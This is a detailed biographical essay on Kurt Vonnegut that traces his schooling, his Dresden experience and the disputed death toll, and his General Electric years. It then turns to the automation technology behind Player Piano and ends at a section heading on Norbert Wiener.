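# Kurt Vonnegut: From General Electric Publicist to Novelist of Technology

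## Life and career: chemistry student, prisoner of war, anthropologist, novelist

Kurt Vonnegut (1922–2007) was an American novelist from Indianapolis who became famous at forty-six with *Slaughterhouse-Five* (1969), a novel about the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. He published fourteen novels. The first, *Player Piano* (1952), imagines an America in which machines have taken over nearly all work. It is the main reason he belongs in the history of warnings about automation, the use of machines to run other machines with little or no human labour or judgement.

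A novelist can imagine what people would do all day in such a future and whether they would like it, which an engineer's forecast can omit, though a novel cannot show that the future is coming. Vonnegut's preparation for this work was odd. He had studied chemistry, mechanical engineering and anthropology, mostly without success, dug corpses out of the burnt city of Dresden, and written publicity for General Electric, which built the machines. It is hard to tell how much of this explains his view of technology, partly because he told his life story many times and kept changing it.

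### Cornell and the army

Vonnegut's father and grandfather were architects, and he wanted to be one too. But the Depression had left his father's office without work, and both his father and his elder brother Bernard, a scientist, pressed him to study something useful. In 1940 he entered Cornell University, in Ithaca, New York, as a biochemistry student. He had little talent for it. "I was flunking everything by the middle of my junior year," he admitted, as quoted in the Indiana Historical Society's *Kurt Vonnegut Jr., Indianapolis, and Slaughterhouse-Five* (2020). Cornell Alumni Magazine's book review *New biography of Kurt Vonnegut Jr. '44 is revealing but uneven* mentions failures only in biochemistry and organic chemistry, and adds that he was apparently more disappointed to realise he would never be editor-in-chief of the student newspaper.

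He put his effort into that newspaper, the *Cornell Daily Sun*. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary, *His popular novels blended social criticism, dark humor* (2007), he was its managing editor and wrote a humour column three times a week. The Cornell Daily Sun's own tribute, *In Memoriam* (2007), lists him as assistant managing editor and associate editor, and is more likely to be right. In his writing for the paper, he argued against American entry into the war until Pearl Harbor. He remained grateful to the *Sun*, telling its anniversary dinner in 2005 that it "showed me what to do with my life, and I did it".

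*Remembering Kurt Vonnegut Jr. ’44* (The Cornell Daily Sun, 2007) includes a column from October 1942 in which Vonnegut, then an undergraduate, jokes about factory work. He had spent the summer on a 900-acre Indiana stock farm at 17 cents an hour. Another farmhand, a Mr. Bloomer, who Vonnegut says had the IQ of a small dog, had since gone to Allison Engines, where he was making more than fifty dollars a week "running a machine that requires the IQ of a small dog". Farming, Vonnegut wrote, took plain hard work "for which there is no scientific substitute". His complaint is about wages, but the joke depends on the idea that a machine can make its operator's abilities irrelevant. Ten years later he built a novel on that idea.

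He left Cornell in January 1943 and joined the army, which sent him to study mechanical engineering under the Army Specialized Training Program, first at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and then at the University of Tennessee. He failed thermodynamics at both, according to a 1999 letter quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Kurt Vonnegut's Little-Known Carnegie Mellon Connection*. In another letter he called the programme a scheme for "stockpiling college kids" until the army needed riflemen. The army closed the programme in early 1944 and made him an infantry scout in the 106th Division, although he had done his basic training on a very large howitzer.

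### Dresden, and what he said about it

German troops captured Vonnegut in the Battle of the Bulge, the last big German offensive in the west. He gave the date as 19 December 1944 in a letter home the following May, reprinted in Letters of Note's *I’ve been a prisoner of war since December 19th, 1944* (2009), but other accounts give 22 December. The Germans packed the prisoners into boxcars, sixty to a car, and on Christmas Eve British aircraft attacked the unmarked train and killed about 150 of them. In January a work party of 150 privates went to Dresden, led by Vonnegut because he knew a little German. They lived in a hog barn at a slaughterhouse and worked by day in a local factory, making malt syrup as a food supplement for expectant mothers.

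When bombers attacked Dresden on the night of 13 February 1945, Vonnegut and the other prisoners sheltered in a meat locker below the slaughterhouse. "When we came up the city was gone," he told The Paris Review, in an interview he heavily reworked himself. For days afterwards, the guards marched the prisoners into the ruins to bring the dead out of cellars, where groups of people sat in their chairs as though their hearts had all stopped together. Funeral pyres burned in the city's open spaces.

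Vonnegut's letter and interview, some thirty years apart, give consistent accounts of the cellars and the pyres but differ on a detail one would expect him to remember. In the 1945 letter, he wrote that civilians cursed the prisoners and threw rocks at them as they carried the bodies. In the interview, he said that German soldiers had cordoned off the streets and civilians never saw the work.

The death toll of 250,000 in Vonnegut's letter is a bigger problem. He cannot have counted the dead, and he gave no source, but similar figures were already circulating. DW's *Myths about Dresden 1945 victim numbers debunked* (2025) traces them to Nazi propaganda aimed at neutral countries. Within two weeks of the raid, a Swedish newspaper had put the toll closer to 200,000 than to 100,000. By the 1970s Vonnegut had lowered his figure to 135,000, and he kept using it. A blog post, On Overgrown Path's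 *Vonnegut gets his Dresden facts wrong* (2006), complained that it was still in his last book, *A Man Without a Country*.

Vonnegut took his figure for the Dresden death toll from David Irving, the British author of a 1963 book on the raid and later a notorious Holocaust denier. Irving had relied on an estimate by one man, Hans Voigt. The judge in the libel case that Irving lost in 2000 called Voigt's evidence uncorroborated and put the true toll at 25,000 to 30,000, in a passage that History News Network quotes. A commission of historians appointed by the city of Dresden then spent more than five years on the question. *Abschlussbericht der Historikerkommission zu den Luftangriffen auf Dresden* (2010), its final report, by Neutzner, Schönherr and colleagues, gives a maximum of 25,000.

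That result rests on records of burials and registered deaths. The commission also checked it against other raids. One of its members, Helmut Schnatz, calculated the deaths per ton of bombs for 238 British raids on German cities. The rate was below one in more than nine raids out of ten, and between 11.3 and 14.5 in the few worst firestorms, including Hamburg in 1943. British aircraft dropped about 2,681 tons on Dresden, so a raid as deadly as the worst at Hamburg would have killed around 38,900 people. Irving's figure of 135,000 would require more than three times Hamburg's rate. The commission did not use this method to estimate the true toll, since the rate varies a good deal from raid to raid, but the comparison makes Irving's figure very hard to believe.

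Vonnegut was careless about other things too. He told The Paris Review that Dresden had "no war industries", but The Humanist's *From the Slaughter* lists a rail hub and more than a hundred factories, some of which made poison gas. In *A Man Without a Country* he called the raid a military experiment to find out whether incendiaries could burn down a whole city. According to Neutzner and colleagues, Bomber Command regarded the raid as routine, no different in size or tactics from its nightly raids on other German cities.

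For a writer on technology, the correction that the bombing of Dresden was routine rather than an experiment matters more than the death toll. A routine, unlike an experiment, carries on without anyone deciding on it, because the equipment and the crews are there. That is much closer to what Vonnegut feared in his novels, and in his better moments he described Dresden that way himself. Everyone was ready to go, he said in the interview, and "this machinery for burning down cities was being used".

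In 1973 David Standish of *Playboy* asked Vonnegut whether Dresden had changed him in any way. "No," he answered. "I suppose you'd think so, because that's the cliché." He thought people exaggerated Dresden's importance in his life because his book about it had sold so well. Months of hunger, he said, had made more of an impression. He remembered nothing of the bombing itself, and neither did the war friends he had asked. *The American Scholar*'s *Satirist to the Galaxy* nevertheless places the funeral pyres at the core of his moral vision and comes close to concluding that Dresden turned him against machines.

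Vonnegut's statement is not conclusive. Earlier in the same conversation he had cheerfully warned Standish that everything he said was "horseshit", and he was presumably not indifferent to a raid he spent more than twenty years trying to write about. But anyone who traces *Player Piano* to the firestorm contradicts his own testimony.

### Chicago and the rejected thesis

After the war Vonnegut married Jane Cox and studied anthropology at the University of Chicago on a government grant for veterans, while also working as a news agency reporter. His teacher Robert Redfield, who used the term "folk society" for a small, close community whose members share a way of life, had a lasting influence on him. On a 1994 visit to the campus, described in The University of Chicago Magazine's *A piece of the master*, Vonnegut traced his politics to Redfield. "My politics are based on people forming small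 groups," he told the students, and he thought it madness to try to belong to something as big as the United States.

His education seems to bear on his view of machines. He told Standish in 1973 that Americans were lonely because the factory system had broken up their communities, since people have to move when the jobs move. He thought that living in "primitive communities" again would make them happy, and that curing cancer or getting to Mars would not. On that view, a factory can do harm even if it pays well. His student papers, now at Indiana University, show that he doubted early on that history was headed anywhere in particular. In class notes quoted in Indiana University Libraries' *Kurt Vonnegut*, he denied that there was any "universal drive" in the direction culture had taken.

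Vonnegut also joked about his training in anthropology. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that in a 2001 talk in Chicago he called anthropology a big mistake because he couldn't stand primitive people, then thanked the university for teaching him to stand outside cultures and look at them.

He left in 1947 without his master's degree, and for the rest of his life he complained that the university had rejected his thesis on the shapes of stories. He argued that any story can be drawn on graph paper as a line that rises and falls with the hero's fortunes, and that the shapes a society prefers are as interesting as its pots or spearheads. In *Palm Sunday*, quoted in Open Culture's *Kurt Vonnegut Diagrams the Shape of All Stories in a Master’s Thesis*, he wrote that the faculty turned it down "because it was so simple and looked like too much fun". Standish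 repeated this version and placed the rejection before Vonnegut left Chicago.

According to Indiana University Libraries, Vonnegut's first proposal compared the leaders of Native American uprisings with the Cubist painters of Paris. The uprisings included the Ghost Dance, a religious movement of the late nineteenth century whose followers hoped to see the old life restored. His professors did not accept that topic. In the summer of 1947 he sent them an outline for another on the mythologies of Native American movements, and two of them answered by postcard in late July. Sol Tax thought it looked promising. Fred Eggan thought it looked "OK", suggested some reading and wished him luck, but Vonnegut then quit.

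A biographer of Vonnegut, commenting anonymously on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, told the same story and added that Vonnegut wrote the thesis on story shapes in a few weeks in 1965, when he was teaching at Iowa and wanted a degree. Chicago found it not anthropological enough. An unsigned comment is a weak source for the date, but the postcards are from the time, and they make it hard to believe that the faculty had no use for him. The faculty had refused one topic and encouraged the next, which he never wrote up.

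Around 1970 Harvard invited Vonnegut to teach, and his missing degree became awkward. He asked the University of Chicago's anthropology department to consider one of his novels in place of a thesis. The department chose *Cat's Cradle* (1963), for its picture of the culture and religion of an invented island, and awarded him the degree. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that a rule about previously published work delayed the degree, which it dates to 1971, twenty-four years after he had left; The Chicago Maroon gives 1972. He had long since used the Ghost Dance in *Player Piano*, where the rebels call themselves the Ghost Shirt Society.

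### The freelance years

From 1947 until the start of 1951, Vonnegut worked in the General Electric News Bureau, the company's publicity office in Schenectady, New York.

Selling short stories allowed Vonnegut to leave General Electric. In February 1950 the magazine *Collier's* printed his first story and paid him $750. He told his father that he would bank such cheques until he had a year's salary, which he reckoned would take four more stories. His next story earned $950. Knox Burger, the *Collier's* editor who had coached him, was shocked when Vonnegut resigned, and later insisted that he had never advised him to do so.

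The family moved to Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, and lived on what magazines paid for Vonnegut's stories. His mother, who died in 1944, had hoped to earn a living the same way after his parents lost their money in the Depression. He told The Paris Review that she studied the big magazines "the way gamblers study racing forms" but had no talent for the vulgarity they required. He said that he had plenty of it and found the work easy. The stories did not always pay enough, especially once he and his wife had taken in three orphaned nephews in addition to their own three children. In 1956 he tried to sell a board game of military tactics, but the manufacturer declined it. He opened a Saab dealership in 1957, and it was bankrupt by the end of the year.

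The novels did not help much either. Scribner's published *Player Piano* in 1952, and Granville Hicks, in the *New York Times*, called Vonnegut a "sharp-eyed satirist" and compared the book favourably with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but it sold poorly. Bantam then reissued it in paperback as *Utopia 14*, and Doubleday offered it through its science fiction book club. From then on Vonnegut was labelled a science fiction writer, whether he liked it or not. In 1973 Standish remembered a less kind reception than Hicks's review suggests, in which critics reviewed the book haphazardly because it was a first novel and dropped it when they noticed that it looked like science fiction, "which is to say, trash".

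Vonnegut's next novel, *The Sirens of Titan* (1959), came seven years later as a paperback original with a space-opera cover. *Mother Night* followed two or three years after that, with a cover that suggested something closer to pornography. The literary pages that could have made his name largely ignored him. Standish claimed that neither book received a single review, but that is an exaggeration for *The Sirens of Titan*, which received a few puzzled notices and was nominated for the Hugo Award, the main prize in science fiction.

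The label irritated him and fitted him badly. He had hardly read the cheap science fiction magazines as a boy, preferring H. G. Wells and Bernard Shaw, and other writers in the field made him shy because they wanted to discuss thousands of stories he did not know. He conceded to Standish that most of the writing was terrible. The magazines paid by the word, so nobody could afford a second draft, and he had a theory that the first people to buy IBM's electric typewriter were hacks who wanted to go faster. Whether or not the theory is true, it is typical of Vonnegut in that a new machine and a rate of pay together make the product worse. He credited the magazines only with being able to put a lot of "keen ideas into circulation fast".

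Students discovered Vonnegut before the critics did. Fortune (2023) dates his devoted campus following to the early and middle 1960s, before he had written a bestseller. Standish was part of that following. He picked up *Mother Night* in a bus station in 1962 and went back to college and told everyone about it. *Cat's Cradle* spread in much the same way the following year. By 1965, when *God Bless You, Mr. Rosewater* came out, some critics were paying attention too. But in the middle of the decade he was broke, his books were out of print, and he was thinking of giving up.

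### Iowa and *Slaughterhouse-Five*

A job saved him "like a drowning man," as he more or less put it. An admirer recommended him to the Iowa Writers' Workshop, the University of Iowa's graduate programme in creative writing, and he taught there from 1965 to 1967. He had only one course a term, which left time for his own book. One of his students was John Irving, later the author of *The World According to Garp*, who wrote to him in 1982 calling him the best writer in the country. Vonnegut said his students at Iowa and Harvard wrote beautifully but had nothing to write about. He blamed the government for showing them that nobody in power cared what they thought. If the biographer on Blattman's blog has the date right, the story-shapes thesis also belongs to these years, which would fit, since it looks like something a writing teacher would draw on a blackboard.

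In 1967 a Guggenheim fellowship paid for Vonnegut's trip back to Dresden, where many of the great buildings were still in ruins. He had been trying to write about the raid since 1945, but at first he doubted that it was worth a book. When he looked up the *Indianapolis News* coverage after the war, he found half an inch on Dresden, which reported two aircraft lost. Then he came across Irving, who called the raid the largest massacre in European history. Vonnegut told The Paris Review that his reaction was "By God, I saw something after all!" Irving's false figure for the dead thus helped convince him that he had a subject, and it also ended up in the novel. One discarded opening, now in the Indiana University Libraries, gives the dead as "a cool one-hundred and thirty-five grand".

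The other push came from Mary O'Hare, the wife of a friend who had been a prisoner with him. Vonnegut had imagined a war story with parts for John Wayne and Frank Sinatra. She told him that he and her husband had been children during the war, and that pretending otherwise would make war look good to the next generation. He wrote about children instead, and added trips to another planet to give the reader relief, much as Shakespeare used clowns.

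*Slaughterhouse-Five* was published in 1969, during the Vietnam War, and stayed on the bestseller lists for more than three months. In his review for *The New Republic*, Michael Crichton wrote that Vonnegut's earlier novels had attacked "our deepest fears of automation and the bomb". Colleges began to teach the books that critics had overlooked, and *Player Piano* gained the readers it had lacked when it was published in 1952.

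Vonnegut published eight more novels, the last of them *Timequake* in 1997, and became a popular public speaker who spoke often about technology. He had one more bestseller, the essay collection *A Man Without a Country* (2005), and died in New York on 11 April 2007.

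## General Electric, 1947–1951: what the company's records and witnesses show

### The News Bureau

In late August 1947 George Griffin, a public relations executive at General Electric, telephoned Vonnegut and invited him to Schenectady for an interview. Vonnegut's brother Bernard, who already worked there, had recommended him. GE's *Kurt's Cradle* (2016) quotes the biographer Charles Shields as saying that the company wanted "some real journalists" to hunt for stories in its factory and keep the good news coming. Griffin wanted a reporter who also knew some science. Vonnegut had worked for the Chicago news agency and had attended chemistry classes.

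Boyer's *The Brothers Vonnegut*, a review of Ginger Strand's joint biography of the brothers, quotes her description of a factory with forty thousand employees and its own hospital, fire station, foundry and radio station. The News Bureau covered the factory much as a newspaper covers a city, except that every story had to be about something wonderful the company was making. Vonnegut mostly covered the GE Research Laboratory. Strand said on Science Friday's *Kurt Vonnegut in the ‘House of Magic’* (2015) that the laboratory's scientists disliked the nickname "House of Magic", but the publicity men kept using it. Vonnegut told the scholar Robert Musil that he went round asking the scientists what they were up to, and that "every so often a good story would come out of it". In 1973 he told Standish that he had been at the laboratory every day, bothering the crystallographers and the electron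 microscopists.

General Electric had a particular need for good news at the time. The historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011), a history of automatic machine tools first published in 1984, describes the strike of January 1946, when fifteen thousand workers in Schenectady walked out for a raise of two dollars a day and much of the town supported them. The company gave in that March and granted a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Its new vice president, Lemuel Boulware, responded with harder bargaining and a large publicity campaign about the company's generosity and commitment to progress. Noble does not connect Vonnegut's hiring with this campaign. But Vonnegut later told Noble that his own duty had been to release "only stories which would make everyone think well of the company", and he knew which subjects to avoid.

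### What Strand found in the archives

When Standish asked Vonnegut why he had turned to science fiction, he answered that there had been no avoiding it, "since the General Electric Company *was* science fiction". Strand searched the company's archives and found that he meant this fairly literally. Her essay *The Invention of Kurt Vonnegut* matches many company stories to pieces of his fiction.

The closest match is between a press release Vonnegut wrote on ultrasonics, the use of high-frequency sound in industry and medicine, and his later story "The Euphio Question", about a sound that makes everyone who hears it over the radio helplessly happy. A deer that got into the factory inspired "Deer in the Works". Liaquat Ali Khan, the prime minister of Pakistan, toured the plant and became the model for the Shah of Bratpuhr, the foreign visitor in *Player Piano*. A walking, talking refrigerator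 that the company used to sell appliances clearly inspired "Jenny", a story published only after Vonnegut's death. The New Republic's *Kurt Vonnegut’s Electric Literature*, a mostly critical review of Strand's book, adds that memory classes taken by ambitious employees gave him the idea for "Mnemonics". In an early draft, the hero remembers his boss's extension, 717, by picturing him with two seven-shaped hatchets in his body and a dagger in his throat.

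Strand also pairs OMIBAC, a computer at General Electric, with EPICAC, the fictional computer that falls in love. She mistakenly calls OMIBAC a "differential analyzer", which was a different machine. According to GE's internal computer history, which includes an interview with the manager Ken Geiser, the company built its differential analyzer between 1938 and 1940. It was about a hundred feet long and entirely mechanical. The rotation of its shafts represented the quantities in an equation, and engineers changed a multiplier by changing a gear. OMIBAC, built in 1948 and 1949 with Air Force money, was electronic and digital. It had about 3,000 vacuum tubes, stored about 1,500 numbers on a magnetic drum, did about eighty operations a second and printed its answers by teletype.

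If anything, the correction helps Strand's case, since a machine that types is a better model for a computer that writes love poems than a hundred feet of gears. *The Rise and Fall of the General Electric Corporation Computer Department* (Lee, 1995) explains that the company built computers like OMIBAC only to special order and had a policy of not competing with IBM. OMIBAC may not have been the only model. According to GE (2013), General Electric was also the first company to use ENIAC, the Army's electronic computer, on engineering problems. The name EPICAC is at least as close to ENIAC as it is to OMIBAC.

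Geiser told a story about engineers preparing to show OMIBAC to the Air Force. They left the machine running overnight on a single problem and found pages of nonsense in the morning. The next night was no better. Then they had a man sit up with it, and it made no mistakes, so they wondered whether it had been lonely. The fault was in the small neon lamps in its circuits, which switched at a different voltage in the dark, and whoever went home last had been turning off the lights. No one reports that Vonnegut had heard this story before he wrote about a lovesick computer.

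A company that size produced many odd stories, and some were bound to resemble something in Vonnegut's work by accident. Strand's better matches are safer than this one because Vonnegut was in the publicity office when those stories passed through it, and he wrote the one about ultrasonics himself. These matches are good evidence of where he got his material but much weaker evidence of what he thought about it, since he was paid to sound delighted and could have written the same press release if he was disgusted.

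### Bernard Vonnegut, Irving Langmuir and ice-nine

Kurt's brother Bernard, eight years older, was a chemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had studied the icing of aircraft during the war. At General Electric he worked with Irving Langmuir, the first scientist in private industry to win a Nobel Prize, and with Vincent Schaefer, who was trying to make snow in a home freezer. Schaefer lined the freezer with black velvet, shone a lamp into it and breathed into it. His breath formed a cloud of supercooled droplets, which are still liquid below water's freezing point. One day, when the laboratory was too hot for the freezer to keep up, he put in a block of dry ice to cool it, and the cloud turned to snow.

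Bernard then found that silver iodide worked too. A supercooled droplet can stay liquid for a long time if it has nothing to freeze onto, and silver iodide particles provide a surface for freezing. The ice crystals then grow until they are heavy enough to fall. In its annual report for 1947, General Electric called the control of weather "probably the most remarkable achievement of the year".

The military was interested at once. A general told newspapers that the first nation to plot the paths of air masses "will dominate the globe", and the company brought in the Army, which supplied aircraft and pilots for what became Project Cirrus. Bernard seeded clouds from a B-17 bomber. British Lancasters had started the firestorm in Dresden, and American B-17s bombed the city the next day, so Strand is not quite right to call the B-17s "the very same planes" that had firebombed Bernard's brother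 there.

Strand thinks that Bernard's predicament inspired Kurt's first successful story, "Report on the Barnhouse Effect", in which a professor has to keep the army from turning his discovery into a weapon. This is very plausible, since the story has a "Project Wishing Well" that parallels Project Cirrus, and Vonnegut sold it in late 1949, while the seeding flights were under way. But Strand goes further, saying that Bernard was increasingly worried about the military and about careless use of his method, and that Kurt was observing this.

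Kurt remembered it differently, at least in 1973. He told Standish that the laboratory's scientists around 1949 were "all innocent" and did not worry about what anyone might do with their discoveries. He did say that Bernard had always tried to be alert to violent uses of his work. But he also described his brother's shock, about a year before the interview, on learning that the United States had been seeding clouds over Indochina. These statements roughly agree if Bernard was the exception. A letter from the time would be better evidence, but The New Republic complains that Strand, who read the private letters, almost always paraphrases them. It is also unclear why Bernard left General Electric in 1952. The New Republic takes Strand to mean that his conscience drove him out, whereas Boyer, summarising the same book, mentions that he disliked being told to work on transistors.

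Langmuir cared a great deal about rainmaking, and he seems to have been more interested in applications than Vonnegut suggested. Vonnegut described him as childlike in company and said he claimed that the truth could never hurt human beings and that he had no interest in the applications of what he found. But Langmuir's group hoped for full control of the weather, for civilian and military purposes, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, and he fought the US Weather Bureau over whether seeding had changed the rainfall in New Mexico in the summer of 1949. His statistics were wrong because he treated the rain in each area as independent of the rain next door. A storm that wets one area will probably wet the other, so his evidence looked much stronger than it was. (Strand cites a later study in Wyoming, which found that seeding the right clouds can add 5 to 15 per cent to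 a winter storm.) If Vonnegut's portrait is accurate, Langmuir did not worry that the applications might do harm.

Vonnegut took the idea of ice-nine from Irving Langmuir. When H. G. Wells visited Schenectady in the early 1930s, Langmuir tried to entertain him with a story idea about a form of ice stable at room temperature. Wells did nothing with it. In his Paris Review interview, which GE quotes, Vonnegut said that after Wells and then Langmuir died, he thought, "Finders, keepers – the idea is mine."

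The dates contradict Vonnegut's claim that he took the idea after Langmuir died. Langmuir died in 1957, but Strand found that Vonnegut had completed an early version of *Cat's Cradle*, called "Ice-9", while he was still at General Electric, when Langmuir was alive and working with Vonnegut's brother. Vonnegut was presumably remembering the novel's publication in 1963 rather than the draft.

Langmuir had supplied the idea for ice-nine, an impossible substance, but Bernard contributed to it too. Strand told Science Friday that the novel describes ice-nine in the same words Bernard used when he told Kurt about his own invention, cloud seeding with silver iodide. Both substances set off freezing in water that is already cold enough to be solid. A speck of silver iodide can do this in a supercooled cloud. Ice-nine melts at 114.4 degrees Fahrenheit, so a single crystal would be enough to freeze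 practically all the water on earth.

### The milling machine

Vonnegut traced *Player Piano* to one machine that is hard to identify. In a 1973 interview he called it a "computer-operated milling machine", built to cut the rotors of jet engines and gas turbines. He compared the rotors' awkward shape to a Brancusi sculpture and said it was very expensive to have a machinist make one. He dated the machine to 1949 and said the men working on it foresaw all sorts of machines "being run by little boxes and punched cards".

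Four years later Vonnegut described the machine again, in letters to Noble. He still called it a milling machine for turbine blades, but he no longer mentioned a computer or cards, and he now said it was a secret. He said the men who showed it to him were sheepish and wanted no publicity, because the union would have warned its members that they might lose their jobs. Their worry about the union is plausible, because Noble's history describes almost continual disputes in the Schenectady shops over faster machines and piece rates. Lathe operators walked out in early 1949, as did three hundred men in the Industrial Control Division in August 1950. Two young engineers in that division, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, had been working since 1946 on a way to run machine tools automatically.

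The engineers called their method record-playback. A skilled machinist makes a part by hand, or a stylus traces a template, while a small generator on each axis of the machine turns its position into an electrical signal. A magnetic tape stores the signal for each axis on its own track, along with a reference signal that keeps them synchronized. To make the next part, the operator plays the tape. The controls repeatedly compare the recorded position with the actual one and drive the motors until the two match. The machine repeats the original movements to within a thousandth of an inch. The engineers demonstrated the method in 1947. They did all the cutting for the recordings themselves and, as Holmes recalled, "didn't go tell the union about the project".

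In numerical control, a programmer works out the tool's movements from the drawing instead of recording a performance, and codes them as numbers, usually on punched tape, for the machine to follow. Complicated shapes take a lot of arithmetic, so programmers soon need a computer. MIT began developing the method for the Air Force in 1949, according to an outline of Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, and first showed a working machine in 1952.

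So Vonnegut can hardly have seen a computer running a milling machine in Schenectady in 1949. OMIBAC was in use elsewhere, and record-playback needed no computer. A milling machine did run on punched cards at about this time, but at the University of Texas, where it cut parts for a gunnery trainer. The anthropologist David Price, in Portside's *Kurt Vonnegut Warned Us About the Dangers of Automation*, says that Vonnegut saw a prototype of record-playback. That is probably right, though Price offers no evidence beyond what is in Noble. But the machine that Holmes and Peaslee demonstrated was a lathe, which moved in two dimensions and could not have cut a turbine blade. The company later sold tape controls for three-axis milling machines, and it is quite possible that it had an experimental one in 1949, but the detail of the blades comes from Vonnegut.

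The best evidence is Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, because he wrote it within a couple of years of seeing General Electric's record-playback machine. The novel's factory runs on a loop of magnetic tape that holds the movements of one master machinist at his lathe. This matches record-playback in enough detail that somebody must have explained it to him.

Vonnegut may have merged the two methods in memory. The word "computer" looks like a later addition, since by 1973 it was the natural name for any machine tool that ran itself. He said only that the men expected other machines to use punched cards, and they may well have. Noble quotes an engineer who said that the company stopped pushing record-playback after 1949, when it accepted an order for numerical control equipment worth several million dollars. Much of the confusion between the two methods may already have existed at General Electric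 at the time.

The difference mattered to workers because record-playback needed a machinist to make a new tape for every new part. Noble believes this is why managers did not want it. A machinery engineer joked, "Do what I say, not what I do," and Earl Troup of General Electric said that under record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Numerical control moved that control to the office. Noble complains that Vonnegut blurred this distinction, and he has a point, because in *Player Piano* the engineers record one machinist for one afternoon and never need him again.

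There were also practical reasons for dropping the system. It had about two hundred vacuum tubes, it repeated any error in the template, and machine tool builders were not interested. "No one wanted it," Holmes concluded. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its history of the machines but not its suggestion that automation almost inevitably robs workers of their skill. In an exchange of letters with Fallows, B. Kuttner, the president of a tooling firm, objected that small workshops were using numerical control quite differently from the aerospace plants Noble had studied.

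In his letters to Noble, Vonnegut wrote that some of the older men on the project were sentimental about the skilled workers and spoke frankly of the unhappiness that automation would cause. "Their unease, in fact, inspired me to write *Player Piano*," he said. He was writing more than twenty-five years afterwards, and in the 1973 interview he had mentioned only his own unease. Holmes thought the book was nonsense and that its author "imbibed too much".

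### Leaving

Vonnegut also had more ordinary reasons for writing. *When Kurt Vonnegut Met Sammy Davis* (Destiny, 2007) quotes his 1999 recollection: "I needed more money than GE would pay me." He also wanted, if possible, "more self-respect". For a long time he got neither. *Everything Was Beautiful and Nothing Hurt* (The Rumpus, 2009) reprints several rejections, including one from *The Atlantic* in 1948 and another from a literary agency that liked his "brisk style" but doubted that editors would. He wrote in the evenings and kept to a timetable of three days to revise a story, about ten to write a new one, and three weeks for the first chapter of *Player Piano*.

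The $750 that *Collier's* paid for "Barnhouse" came to $675 after the agent's commission. Vonnegut had reckoned that five such cheques would equal a year's salary, which would put his General Electric pay at about $3,500. Boyer says that he left after selling five stories, so he seems to have kept to his plan. GE and Boyer date his departure to 1950, and other accounts to 1 January 1951. *The New Republic* says he resigned in December, so the dates are consistent if he gave notice then and stayed to the end of the year.

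After Vonnegut sent in the first draft of *Player Piano*, he asked his editor not to advertise it as a satire of one of the world's largest corporations. His brother Bernard still worked there, and Bernard's career "might suffer through guilt by association", as Shields puts it. The request is better evidence of what Vonnegut meant by the book than anything Strand could have found in the company's files, because it shows that he expected people to recognise General Electric. He later told the interviewer Cargas that the novel was about Schenectady, and that it had seemed a fantasy of the future only to critics "who had never seen the place".

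No bookshop in Schenectady would stock *Player Piano*. Bernard reported a sort of underground traffic in copies from New York City, and Noble says people at General Electric read them eagerly, if only to see whether they or their friends were in the book.

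## Machines in the fiction, from Player Piano to Hocus Pocus

Vonnegut's fiction is better evidence of what he thought about machines than his press releases are, because nobody was paying him to sound enthusiastic. But his characters' speeches about technology, though often good, aren't necessarily his own opinions. A speech is stronger evidence if the plot supports it or if Vonnegut said much the same in his own name, and weaker if the speaker tells lies for fun, as the best speaker in *Player Piano* does.

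### How Ilium works

The town of Ilium in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) has three parts: one for the managers and engineers, one for the machines, and Homestead, across the river, where almost everybody else lives. While the workers were away fighting in a war after the Second World War, the managers learned to run the factories with hardly any of them. The workers came home, rioted and smashed machines, and the government jailed thousands of them under new antisabotage laws. Ten years later the town is quiet, and Vonnegut writes that few daily routines would change if someone dynamited the bridge to Homestead.

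The hero, Paul Proteus, manages the Ilium Works at thirty-five. As young engineers, he and two colleagues recorded the master machinist, Rudy Hertz, turning a shaft for a small motor. Rudy was about to retire, the attention flattered him, and the engineers bought him a beer. The tape now drives fifty lathes at once. The lathes are old and worn, but Paul reckons they waste only a tenth as much as human operators did.

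Paul meets Rudy again in a Homestead saloon, where Rudy, proud to know such an important man, puts a nickel in the player piano in Paul's honour. Watching the keys move by themselves, Rudy says, "You can almost see a ghost sitting there playing his heart out," unaware that he is describing himself. Morse's *Sensational Implications*, a scholarly article on the novel, quotes the critic Tony Tanner's observation about the title that a piano player uses a machine to make his own music, while a player piano makes the pianist redundant.

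The tape controls how the machines make a product, and a computer called EPICAC, in Carlsbad Caverns, determines how many they make. Paul's deputy sets the machines to produce as many refrigerator backs as EPICAC calculates that the economy can absorb. According to Morse, EPICAC also determines which books people should read and which degrees universities may offer, and the president calls it "the greatest individual in history" without irony. Private companies own the factories, however, so the system is not state socialism. A committee of the companies' leaders coordinates them, and the government taxes the machines to pay the people they have displaced.

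Other machines sort the population. A national test decides who goes to college, and anyone can look up anyone else's IQ at the police station. Each graduate's aptitude profile, which includes a score for personality, is recorded as a pattern of holes in a personnel card. People who cannot earn a living by doing a job better than a machine must join the army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, which its members call the "Reeks and Wrecks". Paul finds about forty of them on the bridge, watching one man fill a pothole two feet wide.

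Vonnegut gives the engineers a fairly good defense of all this. Paul's wife, Anita, points out that a man in the Corps has food, clothes and a home, just as he would if he were still swearing at a machine and striking every year. At the Meadows, the island camp where ambitious managers sing team songs each summer, actors make the same case in a play. AEI's *“Player Piano” (Revisited) in the Age of AI* (2023), a think tank's blog post, gives the figures. John Averageman earned $145 a week as a machinist and gets $30 in the Corps, so a character called the Radical concludes that his standard of living has fallen by eighty per cent. A Young Engineer asks whether he owned a twenty-eight-inch television or a radar stove in the old days. He did not, because "them things were for the rich folks", and the engineer wins the argument. If nobody in Ilium is poor by the old measure, Vonnegut's complaint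 must be about something other than poverty.

(The Meadows is a satire on a General Electric camp, and Vonnegut liked to boast that the company shut its island down after the book came out. Morse cites a history of the company according to which it had already fallen out of use by the 1950s.)

### What Vonnegut took from Norbert Wiener

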